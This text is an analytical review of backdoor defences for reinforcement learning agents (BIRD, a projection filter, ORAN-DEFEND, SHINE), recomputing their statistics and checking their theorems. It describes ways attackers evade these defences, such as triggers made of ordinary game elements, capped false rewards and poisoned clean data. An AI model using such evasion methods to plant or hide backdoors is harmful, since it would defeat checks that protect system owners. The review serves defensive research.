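where η_max is the largest reward difference possible in that environment. The score lies between −1 and 1, and BIRD flags the agent if it is −0.9 or lower. Suppose η_max is 300 points and an agent averages 300. If the perturbation reduces its average to 12, the score is −0.96 and the agent fails. If it still averages 60, the score is −0.8 and it passes.

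Chen and colleagues assume the owner must judge each agent alone, with no clean agents for comparison. They chose such a strict cut-off to rule out false positives. They expected it to miss few backdoors because a restored trigger should push a backdoored agent's score close to −1.

Chen and colleagues point out that this expectation holds only for well-trained agents, and they advise a more conservative threshold when some backdoored agents may be poorly trained. A backdoored agent that averages 200 points in the same game can lose at most 200, so its score cannot fall below −0.67. Catching this agent would require a threshold closer to zero, which would also flag a clean agent that loses most of its reward to a harmless distraction.

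Competitive games raise a similar problem, because even a good agent loses many of its matches. In You Shall Not Pass, the true trigger cut the backdoored agents' win rate from 52.8% to 16.5%. That drop gives a score of −0.36 when divided by the possible range of 100 points, and still only −0.69 when divided by the agents' original win rate. BIRD uses rewards rather than wins, so its scores may differ, but a threshold of −0.9 is hard to interpret without a fixed value for η_max.

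An attacker who knows the threshold could also aim to stay above it with a trigger that cuts the agent's reward by 80%. Like PolicyCleanse, BIRD cannot detect a backdoor that leaves the reward unchanged.

### Recovering the errors from the F1 scores

Chen and colleagues tested BIRD in nine attack scenarios: four Atari games, three contests between simulated robots, and two teams of cooperating agents in the combat game SMAC. They trained one team with the QMIX algorithm and the other with COMA. On the Atari games they used TrojDRL's untargeted attack, which they consider harder to detect than the targeted one. Each scenario had five backdoored agents and five clean ones.

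They report the results as F1 scores. F1 combines the share of flagged agents that are backdoored with the share of backdoored agents that the detector flags:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of backdoored agents flagged, FP the number of clean agents flagged, and FN the number of backdoored agents missed. A perfect detector scores 1. With only ten agents, few combinations of errors are possible, so a reader can work backwards from the score to the errors. The table lists the errors inferred this way, assuming each value comes from one set of ten. The Space Invaders tests vary the trigger's shape, its size and the share of training states that carry it. The default is a 3 × 3 square in 10% of states.

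| Test | F1 | Clean agents flagged, of 5 | Backdoored agents missed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC team trained with COMA | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Qbert | 0.909 | 1 | 0 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.667 | 1, 3 or 5 | 2, 1 or 0 respectively |
| Space Invaders, default trigger | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders, circle | 0.909 | 1 | 0 |
| Space Invaders, triangle | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders, 5 × 5 square | 0.833 | 2 | 0 |
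| Space Invaders, 7 × 7 square | 0.889 | 0 | 1 |
| Space Invaders, trigger in 20% of states | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders, trigger in 40% of states | 0.889 | 0 | 1 |

On Qbert, BIRD flagged every backdoored agent but also one clean agent in five. Its F1 was still 0.909 because half the agents in the test were backdoored. If only 10 agents in 1,000 were backdoored, BIRD would flag all 10 along with 198 clean ones at the same error rates, and its F1 would be 0.09.

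For the Space Invaders tests, Chen and colleagues trained new backdoored agents for each variation but used the same five clean agents throughout. BIRD flagged none of the five clean agents in most tests, one in the circle test and two in the 5 × 5 test. The threshold had not changed either, so the verdicts must have varied because of chance in the procedure, most likely in the trigger search, which relies on random samples.

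BIRD flagged clean agents in 3 of these 35 verdicts, or 9%, but 35 verdicts on five agents are much weaker evidence than 35 verdicts on different agents would be. Yu and colleagues measured 12 minutes for BIRD's trigger search on Atari agents, so an owner could repeat it several times and flag an agent only if most of the searches flag it. That would remove false flags caused by an unlucky search, but not those caused by a real weakness in a clean agent.

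The tests with no false flags are also weak evidence. If the false positive rate is f, five clean agents all pass with probability (1 − f)⁵, which stays above 5% until f reaches 45%. The single false flag on Qbert is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 1% to 66%. The true positive rate is similarly uncertain and could be as low as 55%, even though BIRD caught all five backdoored agents.

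Chen and colleagues also say that BIRD is insensitive to small changes in the threshold. This is plausible if most clean agents score near zero and most backdoored ones near −1, but it does not make the verdicts accurate. A clean agent flagged at a threshold of −0.9 would also be flagged at −0.7 or −0.5, and the owner could clear it only by setting the threshold between −0.9 and −1. Five clean agents are also too few to reveal much sensitivity, because if a looser threshold raised the false positive rate from 2% to 10%, all five would still pass 59% of the time. A year later, Yuan and colleagues, two of whom had worked on BIRD, gave sensitivity to the threshold as a reason to skip detection.

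### Trigger size as the score

The main alternative to measuring lost reward is to measure the trigger's size, as Neural Cleanse does for image classifiers. Chen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and a newer method called Pixel, treating the agent's actions as classes, on the six scenarios that have a patch trigger and a fixed list of actions. Both methods detected backdoored agents poorly in all six, and BIRD did much better.

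Neural Cleanse does poorly partly because it often reconstructs the wrong trigger. Yuan and colleagues compared its reconstructed triggers with the real ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Neural Cleanse scored between 0.22 and 0.30 on three Atari games and 0.05 on SMAC. FeatureRE, another method built for classifiers, scored between 0.90 and 0.96, so a method can treat actions as classes and still reconstruct the trigger well.

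To test BIRD's score separately from its search for triggers, Chen and colleagues took the triggers BIRD had found and flagged agents whose trigger was smaller than a threshold.

| Scenario | F1 with lost reward as the score | F1 with trigger size as the score |
|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| SMAC team trained with COMA | 1.000 | 0.347 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.667 | 0.263 |

Trigger size is likely to do worse because a clean agent can also have a small pattern that disrupts it, and a pattern's size does not show how much harm it does.

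But the figures for trigger size are hard to explain. Chen and colleagues say that they tuned the size threshold carefully and report the best result. With five backdoored and five clean agents, a threshold high enough to flag all ten would give an F1 of 0.667, yet all three tuned results are lower. No set of verdicts on ten such agents gives 0.347 or 0.263. The figures may be averages over several runs, or reflect another way of choosing the threshold, and they are poor evidence of how much better lost reward works than trigger size. On You Shall Not Pass, BIRD's own F1 of 0.667 is no better than flagging every agent.

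### Repairing a flagged agent

Chen and colleagues first tried to repair the agents by showing them the restored trigger while giving them the true reward. The agents learned to ignore the restored trigger but often still responded to the real one, which looked somewhat different. Their performance in the clean environment also tended to fall.

BIRD's repair relies on the two triggers activating many of the same neurons. It feeds the agent observations that contain the restored trigger, finds the 10 to 30 most active neurons, and sets their weights to zero. It then retrains the whole policy with the true reward, periodically adding the restored trigger to the game.

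To protect the agent's ordinary behaviour, the retraining must keep the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one below a limit on observations without the trigger. KL divergence here measures how much the two policies' probabilities over possible actions differ. Chen and colleagues prove that the change in expected reward is at most a constant times the largest KL divergence in any state the original agent visits. Keeping the policies close therefore limits the possible loss of reward, though the guarantee may be loose if the constant is large.

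The results below are averages over the five backdoored agents in each scenario. The first four rows are scores and the others are win rates.

| Scenario | Clean environment, before repair | Clean environment, after | Poisoned environment, before repair | Poisoned environment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 320 | 8 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 529 | 19 | 543 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 13,389 | 150 | 12,694 |
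| Seaquest | 1,719 | 1,741 | 146 | 1,686 |
| SMAC, QMIX | 74.4% | 70.2% | 6.5% | 70.9% |
| SMAC, COMA | 93.0% | 89.2% | 1.3% | 90.7% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% | 48.2% | 16.5% | 46.7% |
| Sumo | 28.9% | 27.2% | 11.2% | 25.1% |
| Ant race | 49.7% | 44.2% | 22.5% | 43.1% |

The repair restored most of the lost performance in every scenario. Resetting the neurons was essential. Without that step, the COMA team won only 6.7% of its poisoned games and the Qbert agents scored nothing. An attacker can try to defeat the reset by training the agent so that no neuron becomes unusually active. When Chen and colleagues trained five Space Invaders agents this way, the repair still raised the agents' average poisoned score from 170 to 512.

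The loss of performance in the clean environment was modest but fairly consistent. Space Invaders scores fell by 13%, and all five win rates fell by 1.7 to 5.5 percentage points. Each of these drops is roughly within the variation between agents, but all five win rates would seldom fall by chance alone.

None of these figures measures d, the harm from treating a clean agent, and the reset could do more harm to a clean agent than to a backdoored one. In a backdoored agent, the most active neurons probably include some that serve the backdoor, and losing those doesn't hurt ordinary play. A clean agent has no such neurons, so the reset would erase useful ones, which retraining would then have to rebuild. On the other hand, BIRD flags a clean agent only if the perturbation it found destroys nearly all of the agent's reward, so training the agent to withstand that perturbation would at least fix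 a real weakness. Without a trial on clean agents, an owner cannot tell which effect is larger.

### Attacks that keep rewards looking normal

BIRD relies on the attacker having paid such a high false reward that the trigger stands out in the value network. An attacker can avoid this by limiting the false rewards, so that states with the trigger look no more valuable than others. Yu and colleagues tested BIRD's repair against an attack of this kind. They measured the share of the lost performance that the repair recovered:

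mitigation rate = (poisoned score after repair − poisoned score before) / (clean score − poisoned score before).

BIRD's mitigation rate was 0.883 on ordinary attacks and 0.641 on the attack with limited rewards. An agent that falls from 300 points to zero when it sees the trigger would recover to 265 points at the first rate and 192 at the second. The rate was 0.737 when the trigger was a patch that appeared in each corner of the screen in turn over four time steps. Yu and colleagues attribute both drops to BIRD failing to identify the trigger properly. The same failure would affect detection, because a backdoored agent that does not react to the restored trigger keeps its reward and is not flagged.

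The 0.883 appears to reflect Chen and colleagues' own tests, while the 0.641 comes from a newer test by a team proposing a rival defence, so some of the gap may be due to differences between the two set-ups. For ordinary attacks, Yu and colleagues' BIRD figures match Chen and colleagues' original results once those are rescaled to the new untreated agents. In Breakout, for example, the clean score rises by 7.4% after repair in both papers, and the other seven shared environments agree just as closely. Applying the formula to the original results for these eight environments also gives exactly 0.883.

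An attacker who supplies the value network can more simply deliver the backdoored policy with a clean agent's value network. Chen and colleagues discuss how to extend BIRD to this case and to the case where the owner receives no value network.

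## Projecting every observation: a defence that gives no verdict on the agent

BIRD's repair depends on how well it reconstructs the trigger. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defence that needs no reconstruction. It leaves the agent unchanged and filters its observations, removing whatever does not fit the pattern of observations from normal play. The owner can use the filter on any agent without deciding whether it is backdoored. The defence requires a clean environment, such as an enclosed track for a self-driving car, but no retraining or access to the agent's parameters.

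### How the filter works

An observation is a list of m numbers, so it can be treated as a point in m-dimensional space. Observations from normal play usually fill only part of that space, because pixels and sensor readings depend on one another. The owner runs the agent in the clean environment, collects n observations and applies singular value decomposition, which finds the direction in which the observations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The variances along these directions, from largest to smallest, are λ₁, λ₂, …, λₘ. The owner keeps the first k directions, which span the "safe subspace". The filter then replaces every new observation with the nearest point in that subspace, and the agent acts on the replacement.

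Suppose an agent driving a car receives three numbers: the distance to the nearest obstacle according to a camera, the same distance according to a radar, and an unused input that is always zero. In the clean runs the camera and the radar agree, so every observation has the form (a, a, 0) and lies on a single line. The owner keeps only the direction of that line. Projection then replaces both distances with their average and sets the third number to zero.

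An attacker has trained the agent to accelerate when the unused input is 5. With an obstacle 4 metres away and the trigger present, the observation is (4, 4, 5). The filter turns it into (4, 4, 0), and the agent brakes as it normally would.

On a foggy day, the camera misses a nearby obstacle and reports 8 metres while the radar reports 2. The agent has learned to brake if either distance is below 3, but the filter turns (8, 2, 0) into (5, 5, 0), so the agent does not brake. The filter removes a rare disagreement between sensors in the same way as it removes a trigger, even when the disagreement is genuine and important.

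The owner could preserve this observation by keeping a second direction, the difference between the camera and radar readings, but a trigger that made the two sensors disagree would then also survive the projection. A trigger that adds 3 metres to both readings survives with or without the second direction, because (7, 7, 0) is an ordinary observation.

### What the theorem guarantees

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the filtered agent can lose under attack. They assume that the backdoored agent plays optimally on every observation that normal play can produce, and that the trigger changes observations only in the discarded directions. The attacker may vary the trigger from step to step, as long as triggered observations are not too large on average. Clean observations must stay within a fixed distance of the safe subspace and rarely take extreme values. The agent's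 sensitivity must also be limited, so that its action probabilities for two observations a distance x apart differ by at most Sx in total.

Let each reward lie between 0 and 1, and let a reward t steps ahead count for γᵗ of its value, where γ is slightly below 1. Let V* be the total reward that an optimal agent can expect in the clean environment, and V the total for the filtered agent under attack. With high probability,

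V* − V ≤ [S / (1 − γ)²] × √(λₖ₊₁ + … + λₘ) + ε.

The square root is the typical size of what the filter discards from an ordinary observation. The error ε arises because the owner estimates the directions from a limited sample, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The proof begins with the filtered agent in the clean environment. The filter changes each observation a little, the sensitivity limit restricts how much this can change the agent's actions, and the first term adds up the resulting loss over the whole game. Adding a trigger makes no further difference, because an observation has the same projection with or without it.

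The first term therefore also bounds the harm the filter does when there is no attack. That step of the proof doesn't involve a backdoor, so the bound holds for a clean agent with the same sensitivity and gives a theoretical limit on d, the harm done by treating a clean agent.

The limit is very loose. At γ = 0.99 the highest possible total reward is 100, and the first term multiplies the discarded part by 10,000 × S, so the limit is informative only if S times the discarded part is below 0.01. An agent that switches from one action to another with certainty when it sees a trigger of size a must have a sensitivity S of at least 2/a. Ordinary observations would then have to lie within about 0.005a of the safe subspace. The number of clean observations that the theorem requires also grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 million at γ = 0.99. The theorem shows what the defence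 depends on, but an owner has to measure the actual loss of reward by experiment.

### The number of directions is a threshold

Bharti and colleagues choose k by looking for the first sharp drop in the variances. They tested the filter on two Atari games. In Boxing, the agent reads 32 numbers from the game's memory, and the trigger puts the value 255 in a place that is always zero in normal play. The drop comes after 24 directions. In Breakout, the agent sees four images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and the trigger is a 6 × 6 square. The drop comes near 20,000 directions. In both games, the filtered agent scored worse under attack when k was much too low or much too high.

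This threshold sorts directions instead of agents, but it can still be set wrong. If k is too low, the agent loses useful information, and if it is too high, triggers get through. An owner can measure the first error by running the filtered agent in the clean environment, but not the second, because they don't know the trigger. An owner who tunes k on clean performance alone will therefore tend to keep too many directions.

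Rare observations make the cut-off harder to choose. Suppose the car's camera and radar differ by 6 metres in one observation out of 10,000 and otherwise agree. The variance in the direction of that difference is only 0.0018, so a cut-off of 0.01 would discard the direction. The cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰ that Bharti and colleagues used would keep it, but only if the clean sample included such an observation. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including none, in which case the estimated variance would be zero and no sensible cut-off would keep the direction.

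The sample size also limits k directly, because n observations can vary in at most n directions. Keeping 20,000 directions in Breakout therefore requires at least 20,000 observations. Bharti and colleagues used 32,768 when choosing k for Breakout. They took each one from a separate run of the game so that the observations were independent, though they found that about twice as many correlated observations also worked.

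### Conflicting measurements of the cost

Three later papers measured the filter on Atari games while testing rival defences. Chen and colleagues tested BIRD, Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard, and *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that plans ahead while the agent runs.

| Paper | Game | Clean environment, no filter | Clean, with filter | Change | Poisoned environment, no filter | Poisoned, with filter |
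|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Breakout | 298 | 142 | −52% | 8 | 140 |
| BIRD | Space Invaders | 610 | 238 | −61% | 19 | 325 |
| BIRD | Qbert | 13,488 | 4,941 | −63% | 150 | 6,180 |
| BIRD | Seaquest | 1,719 | 932 | −46% | 146 | 853 |
| BehaviorGuard | Breakout | 445.3 | 212.2 | −52% | 33.1 | 220.7 |
| BehaviorGuard | Space Invaders | 722.2 | 281.8 | −61% | 114.1 | 428.9 |
| BehaviorGuard | Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 901.5 | −46% | 141.2 | 825.1 |
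| Plan2Cleanse | Breakout | 22.93 | 21.46 | −6% | 16.25 | 21.46 |
| Plan2Cleanse | Pong | 1.000 | 0.973 | −3% | 0.033 | 0.973 |

All of these agents were backdoored, so none of the results is a measurement of d.

The BIRD and BehaviorGuard results also appear to come from a single measurement. Scaling BIRD's Breakout result up to BehaviorGuard's unfiltered score gives 142/298 × 445.3 = 212.2, exactly the figure in BehaviorGuard. The same calculation reproduces the clean scores for Space Invaders and Seaquest to the last decimal, and the share of lost reward recovered under attack matches in all three games. Two separate sets of Atari runs would not agree so closely. BehaviorGuard's figures for BIRD's own repair match the original paper in the same way, so Yu and colleagues probably rescaled published results for both defences.

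That leaves one experiment in which the filter roughly halved the agent's score and one in which it lowered the score very little. Two further papers offer indirect evidence, because if projection removes the trigger completely, the agent receives the same observations with and without it, and its score under attack also shows how the filter affects its score in a clean environment. Bharti and colleagues ran the filtered agent only under attack. With enough clean samples, it scored about as well as the unfiltered agent did in the clean environment, though each point on their graphs averages only 20 games. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, repeated the Breakout test with a simple square trigger, and the filtered agent scored slightly above the clean baseline.

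The same reasoning helps explain the BIRD results. With the filter on, the Breakout agents scored 142 without the trigger and 140 with it, and the differences in the other three games were within one standard deviation. The filter probably removed the trigger but also damaged ordinary observations, which lowered the scores. Chen and colleagues suspect this too. With a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰ and a large, varied sample, the filter should barely change an ordinary observation, so Chen and colleagues may have kept fewer directions or fitted them to too little data. A few games can easily provide too little data, because successive frames are nearly identical. For a test of running time, Yu and colleagues fitted the filter on only ten games.

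But sample size cannot be the whole explanation. Chen, Chin and colleagues fitted the filter on 12,000 clean steps, which allows at most 12,000 directions, and still found a loss of only 6% in Breakout. This may be partly because they stopped each Breakout game after 550 steps. If the filter doubled the rate at which the agent misses the ball, the agent would run out of lives in half the time in a full game and score about half as much, but in a short game it might not run out at all. They also stopped Pong after the first point. Their agents also came from a different attack and may have been less sensitive to small distortions.

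In the *Plan2Cleanse* table, the filter's scores are identical with and without the trigger. This could happen if the filter removed the trigger completely and both sets of games started in the same way. But BIRD, which does not filter observations, also has identical scores in the two conditions (19.90 in Breakout and 0.960 in Pong), so the team may have entered the same results for both conditions.

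Even a 6% loss in score would be a serious drawback for a defence applied to every agent. Suppose a clean agent also loses 6%, an untreated backdoor loses the whole Breakout score, and the alternative is to use a detector that flags 95% of backdoored agents and 5% of clean ones, and filter only those. Filtering every agent would then be better only if more than about 55% of agents were backdoored. If the loss is close to zero, as Bharti and colleagues' results suggest, filtering every agent could be worthwhile at a much lower prevalence. Nobody has settled this by running the filter on clean agents over full games.

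The filter also uses computing time at every step, whereas a repair is done once. Yu and colleagues took 56 minutes to fit the filter, and running 1,000 games with it took 77 minutes instead of 14. Vyas and colleagues report that the filter took several days, longer than training the agent.

### Triggers that resemble ordinary observations

The theorem assumes that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace, but an attacker doesn't have to put it there. Vyas and colleagues built a Breakout trigger from ordinary elements of the game, in an arrangement that looks plausible on screen but practically never arises in play. The filter didn't remove it, and the agent did as badly as before, however many clean samples they used. They also varied the number of directions, up to 28,000, and saw only a slight improvement above 25,000.

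Projection fails here because normal play changes all the pixels involved at one time or another, so the directions needed to draw the trigger are already in the safe subspace. Projection removes only directions that normal play never uses, so it can't remove a trigger that combines the remaining directions in an unusual way.

Vyas and colleagues therefore looked for signs of the trigger inside the agent's network. In a grid game where the agent must avoid lava, they trained simple classifiers on the activity of 64 neurons during 10,000 clean episodes. The best results were 92% true positives and 3% false positives, both counted over episodes. The owner could hand control to a person whenever the classifier raised an alarm. This approach again requires a detection threshold, and the share of alarms that are genuine again depends on how often the trigger appears. If it appeared in one episode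 out of 1,000, only about 3% of alarms would be genuine.

### An alert based on what the filter discards

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) combines the filter with an alarm. Its agents are mobile phone network controllers that operators can buy from outside vendors. Each observation is a window of eight signal measurements over 20 time steps, or 160 numbers. The filter runs all the time and keeps 20 directions, fitted on 2,048 clean windows. The defence also measures the length of the residual, the part of each window that the filter discards, and raises an alert if this length exceeds the 99th percentile for clean windows.

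By design, about 1% of clean windows should set off the alert. These controllers act every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, so an operator could expect between 36 and 3,600 false alerts an hour. Uddin and colleagues did not measure the false-positive or false-negative rate at this threshold. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random triggered window has a larger residual than a random clean one. It was between 0.98 and 1.00 for four kinds of attack. If the residuals followed two bell curves of equal width, an area of 0.98 would mean the alert caught only about 72% of triggered windows.

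They did not test the filtered controllers without a trigger either, but their main experiment provides indirect evidence of how they would perform. They removed from the trigger everything that lay inside the safe subspace, so the filter was certain to delete the rest. The controller then received the input it would have received without an attack. Its return was within 0.05 of the unfiltered clean baseline of about 0.17, compared with about −4.7 under attack without the filter. The filter therefore appears to lower the return by only around 1% of the amount that the attack would have.

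But this test could hardly have detected greater harm from the filter, because the controller has only two actions, to maintain the service or to degrade it, and degrading it is never right. A controller that ignored its observations and always maintained the service would score about as well as the clean baseline, so the filter could discard much useful information without lowering the score. This may also be why recovery stayed at 100% when Uddin and colleagues fitted the filter on as few as eight clean samples.

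A second experiment left the triggers whole. The table shows how much of each trigger lay outside the safe subspace. Uddin and colleagues call this the energy fraction, but it is a ratio of lengths, so the percentages inside and outside the subspace do not add up to 100%. The third column is calculated from the second using Pythagoras's theorem.

| Attack | Part of the trigger outside the subspace | Part left after projection | Lost return recovered |
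|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% |

The filter worked only against BadRL, where it removed nearly all of the trigger. It left enough of the SleeperNets trigger in place that the controller still responded to it.

The alert failed on the same three attacks as the filter, so it would not warn an operator when the filter had failed. Its areas under the ROC curve for these attacks were 0.52 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. TrojDRL's triggered windows had smaller residuals on average than clean ones, so lowering the threshold would mostly have added false alerts.

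Uddin and colleagues got better results with a nonlinear filter, an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses each window and then rebuilds it. They trained it on clean windows only. Passing observations through it recovered 94% to 100% of the lost return in all four attacks. But the same caution applies, because a controller that always maintained the service would have recovered all of the lost return.

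Both kinds of filter also depend on clean data. When 10% of the windows used to fit the projection contained the trigger, recovery against the whole BadRL trigger fell from 99.9% to zero, because the safe subspace then included the trigger's directions.

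## SHINE: retraining any agent without deciding whether it is backdoored

SHINE changes the agent itself, whereas the projection filter only edits what the agent observes. Yuan and colleagues reconstruct a trigger from games the agent has lost, then retrain the agent to play well when that trigger is in view. They tested this on both clean and backdoored agents and found that the clean ones performed little or no worse afterwards, so they concluded that users can apply SHINE to any agent. They argue that picking out the backdoored agents is sensitive to the choice of detection threshold, and a user who treats every agent doesn't have to choose one.

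The detectors described so far support the point about thresholds. The claim that retraining an agent with SHINE is harmless rests on one experiment, and the way SHINE works suggests how it could cause harm.

### Finding a trigger in lost games

SHINE needs recordings of the agent in its operating environment, where the trigger may appear at some steps, and the total reward from each game. It does not need a clean environment. Yuan and colleagues assume that the attacker planted one backdoor and that a patch trigger keeps the same shape and position. They also assume that the trigger makes the agent fail, so some of the failed games should contain it.

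The search first looks for the time steps that most affected each game's outcome. It uses an existing method, EDGE, which trains a model to predict a game's final reward from what the agent saw and did. The model converts each time step into a number that reflects the game up to that point, then predicts the reward from a weighted sum of these numbers. The steps with the largest weights matter most to the prediction. In a lost game, they are probably where the agent went wrong, and if the game was poisoned, they probably contain the trigger.

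SHINE then looks for the features that drove the agent's actions at those steps. Suppose a Pong agent has learned to move its paddle down whenever a white patch appears in the corner, and loses a game because of it. The agent still moves down when the search blanks out the ball and the opponent, but not when it blanks out the patch, so the search keeps the patch and discards the rest.

Let s be an observation, a the action the agent took, and m a mask with a 0 or 1 for each feature. Multiplying s by m blanks out every feature whose entry is 0. The search adjusts θ, the probability of keeping each feature, to maximise the average of

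log π(a | s × m) − λR(θ).

The first term is high when the agent would still choose the same action after masking. R(θ) penalizes keeping features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. For a patch trigger, SHINE averages the remaining pixels over the chosen steps to get a pattern. For a trigger in an opponent's moves, it finds a continuous run of critical steps and averages the features that describe the opponent.

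A clean agent also loses games, and the same search then returns whatever caused its ordinary mistakes. To filter out these "false positive triggers", Yuan and colleagues discard any candidate that covers more than a set share of the features, such as 5%. This probably helps in games with moving objects, such as a ball. The ball is in a different place at each critical step, so a single mask that always keeps it visible has to be large, whereas a fixed patch needs only nine pixels. But 5% of an 84 × 84 screen is about 350 pixels, and a clean agent that makes most of its mistakes in one part of the screen could easily yield a candidate small enough to pass.

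### Retraining within a limit

Let R(π, E) again be the total reward that the old policy π can expect in the clean environment E, and R(π, O) the reward it can expect in the operating environment O. SHINE looks for a new policy π′ that makes R(π′, O) as high as possible while keeping R(π′, E) close to R(π, E). The owner has no clean environment in which to measure R(π′, E), so the method limits how much the policy can change:

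maximise L(π′), subject to K_O ≤ ε and K_E ≤ ε.

L(π′) estimates the new policy's reward in O from games that the old policy played:

L(π′) = R(π, O) + Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π′(a | s) A(s, a).

Here ρ(s) is how often the old policy meets state s, and A(s, a) is how much better action a is in that state than the old policy's average choice. The estimate rises as the new policy gives more probability to better-than-average actions. K_O is the average KL divergence between the two policies over all states in the operating environment, and K_E is the average over clean states only. The default limit ε is 0.01. If the divergence in a given state is 0.01, no action's probability there has changed by more than about 7 percentage points.

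The limit on K_O presumably applies to each round of updates, so that many small changes can add up to a large one. If it applied to the whole of the retraining, the agent could hardly unlearn a backdoor. Suppose the trigger appears in 10% of states and the agent takes the attacker's action there 99% of the time. Reducing that to 50% would alone raise K_O to about 0.06.

SHINE needs clean states to estimate K_E, but the environment it takes them from may be poisoned. It compares the masked part of each observation with the candidate trigger and counts the state as poisoned if the two are close, and as clean otherwise. Yuan and colleagues also tested an attacker who puts the trigger in every state, which leaves no clean ones. They made substitutes for clean states by blanking out the suspected trigger. The treated Breakout agent then scored 20.38 in the clean environment, compared with 25.35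 in the standard test and 22.33 before treatment.

### The bound on lost reward

Yuan and colleagues support the limit on K_E with a theorem. If D is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any clean state that the old policy visits, then

|R(π, E) − R(π′, E)| ≤ C × D

for some constant C, to which they give no value. Nothing in the proof requires π to have a backdoor, so the theorem would also limit d, the harm done to a clean agent.

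However, no fixed C makes the inequality true. Consider a game with one step and two actions, one worth 1 point and the other nothing. The old policy picks each action half the time. If the new policy picks the better action 60% of the time, the reward changes by 0.1 and the divergence is 0.0204, so C must be at least 4.9. If it picks that action 51% of the time, the reward changes by 0.01 and the divergence is 0.0002, so C must be at least 50. The required C grows without limit as the policy change shrinks, because the change in reward is proportional to the change in the probabilities, while the divergence is proportional to the square of that change. The proof goes wrong where it bounds a difference in probabilities by a multiple of the divergence. The bound described earlier for BIRD has the same form and fails in the same way.

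A correct version uses the square root. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and future rewards shrink by a factor γ per step, then

|R(π, E) − R(π′, E)| ≤ √(D/2) / (1 − γ)².

Keeping the policies close therefore limits the harm, but less tightly than the theorem suggests. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, SHINE's default limit, the right-hand side is about 707, while the highest possible total reward is 100. The bound is informative only when D is below 0.0002, a fiftieth of that default.

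The theorem also uses D, the largest divergence in any clean state, whereas the algorithm limits K_E, an average that can stay small even if the policy changes greatly in a rare state. With a limit of 0.01, the divergence could reach 5 in one state out of 500 if the policy stayed the same everywhere else. An agent that always braked in that state could then brake there less than 1% of the time. K_E also covers only the states that SHINE judges to be clean. If the candidate trigger is really an ordinary feature of the game, SHINE counts every state that contains it as poisoned, and the limit on K_E does not restrict changes to the agent's behaviour in those states.

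### Eight clean agents

The theory therefore doesn't settle whether SHINE harms clean agents, so this has to be tested by experiment. Yuan and colleagues applied SHINE to clean agents in eight settings, apparently one agent in each, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. They measured performance over 1,000 games. The table shows results in the clean environment, with scores in the first three rows and win rates in the others.

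| Setting | Before treatment | After treatment | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.778 | 0.769 | −1.2% |
| Breakout | 27.50 | 26.27 | −4.5% |
| Space Invaders | 836.4 | 838.2 | +0.2% |
| SMAC, QMIX | 99.8% | 99.6% | −0.2% |
| SMAC, COMA | 96.6% | 97.9% | +1.3% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51.2% | 51.5% | +0.6% |
| Sumo | 35.8% | 35.7% | −0.3% |
| Ant race | 54.5% | 53.8% | −1.3% |

Three of the eight results improved, and only Breakout fell by more than 2%. All eight improved in the operating environment, where the retraining took place. These results are encouraging, and no other defence covered so far has a comparable test on clean agents.

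These results are far from showing that treating every agent is worthwhile. The average relative change is −0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.1% to +0.8% if the eight settings are considered a random sample. With 1% of agents backdoored and the illustrative detector from the first section, the break-even inequality requires the harm to be below about 0.05% of the loss that treatment prevents. Measuring a change that small would take around 5,000 agents.

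Because each setting had only one agent, the results also don't show how much the harm varies between agents. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues treated 12 backdoored Pong agents whose triggers had different shapes and sizes. After treatment, the agents' scores in the operating environment ranged from 0.548 to 0.818, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Repeating the treatment on a single agent gave a standard deviation of only 0.027. If clean agents vary as much as these 12 did, a change of 0.009 in one Pong agent is very little help in predicting the change in another.

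In Breakout, the trigger also disrupted the clean agent. Before treatment, the clean agent scored 27.50 in the clean environment and 19.50 in the operating environment, a drop of 29%. The backdoored agent's score dropped by 27%, from 22.33 to 16.40. Under the standard set by Kiourti and colleagues, a trigger should barely affect a clean policy, so this hardly counts as a backdoor. Treatment raised the clean agent's operating score to 24.99, so the retraining may have taught it to ignore a distracting patch while somewhat worsening its ordinary play.

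A wider limitation is that the clean agents trained and played in operating environments that contained an attacker's trigger. An owner who treats every agent will usually have no attacker and no trigger, which leaves only ordinary mistakes for SHINE to explain. Yuan and colleagues' threat model excludes environments in which the trigger never appears. Their advice to treat arbitrary agents therefore covers a situation they did not test, in which most clean agents would be treated.

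### Retraining on the wrong trigger

Any trigger SHINE identifies in a clean agent is a false positive, and experiments with wrongly restored triggers give some idea of the effect it could have. Yuan and colleagues used SHINE's retraining method to retrain backdoored agents against the triggers that Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE had restored from them. They also retrained agents in the operating environment with no suspected trigger and no limit on KL divergence. The table gives the results in the clean environment.

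| Setting | Untreated | Neural Cleanse trigger | FeatureRE trigger | No trigger | SHINE trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.680 | 0.136 | 0.293 | 0.286 | 0.734 |
| Breakout | 22.33 | 12.66 | 22.57 | 21.82 | 25.35 |
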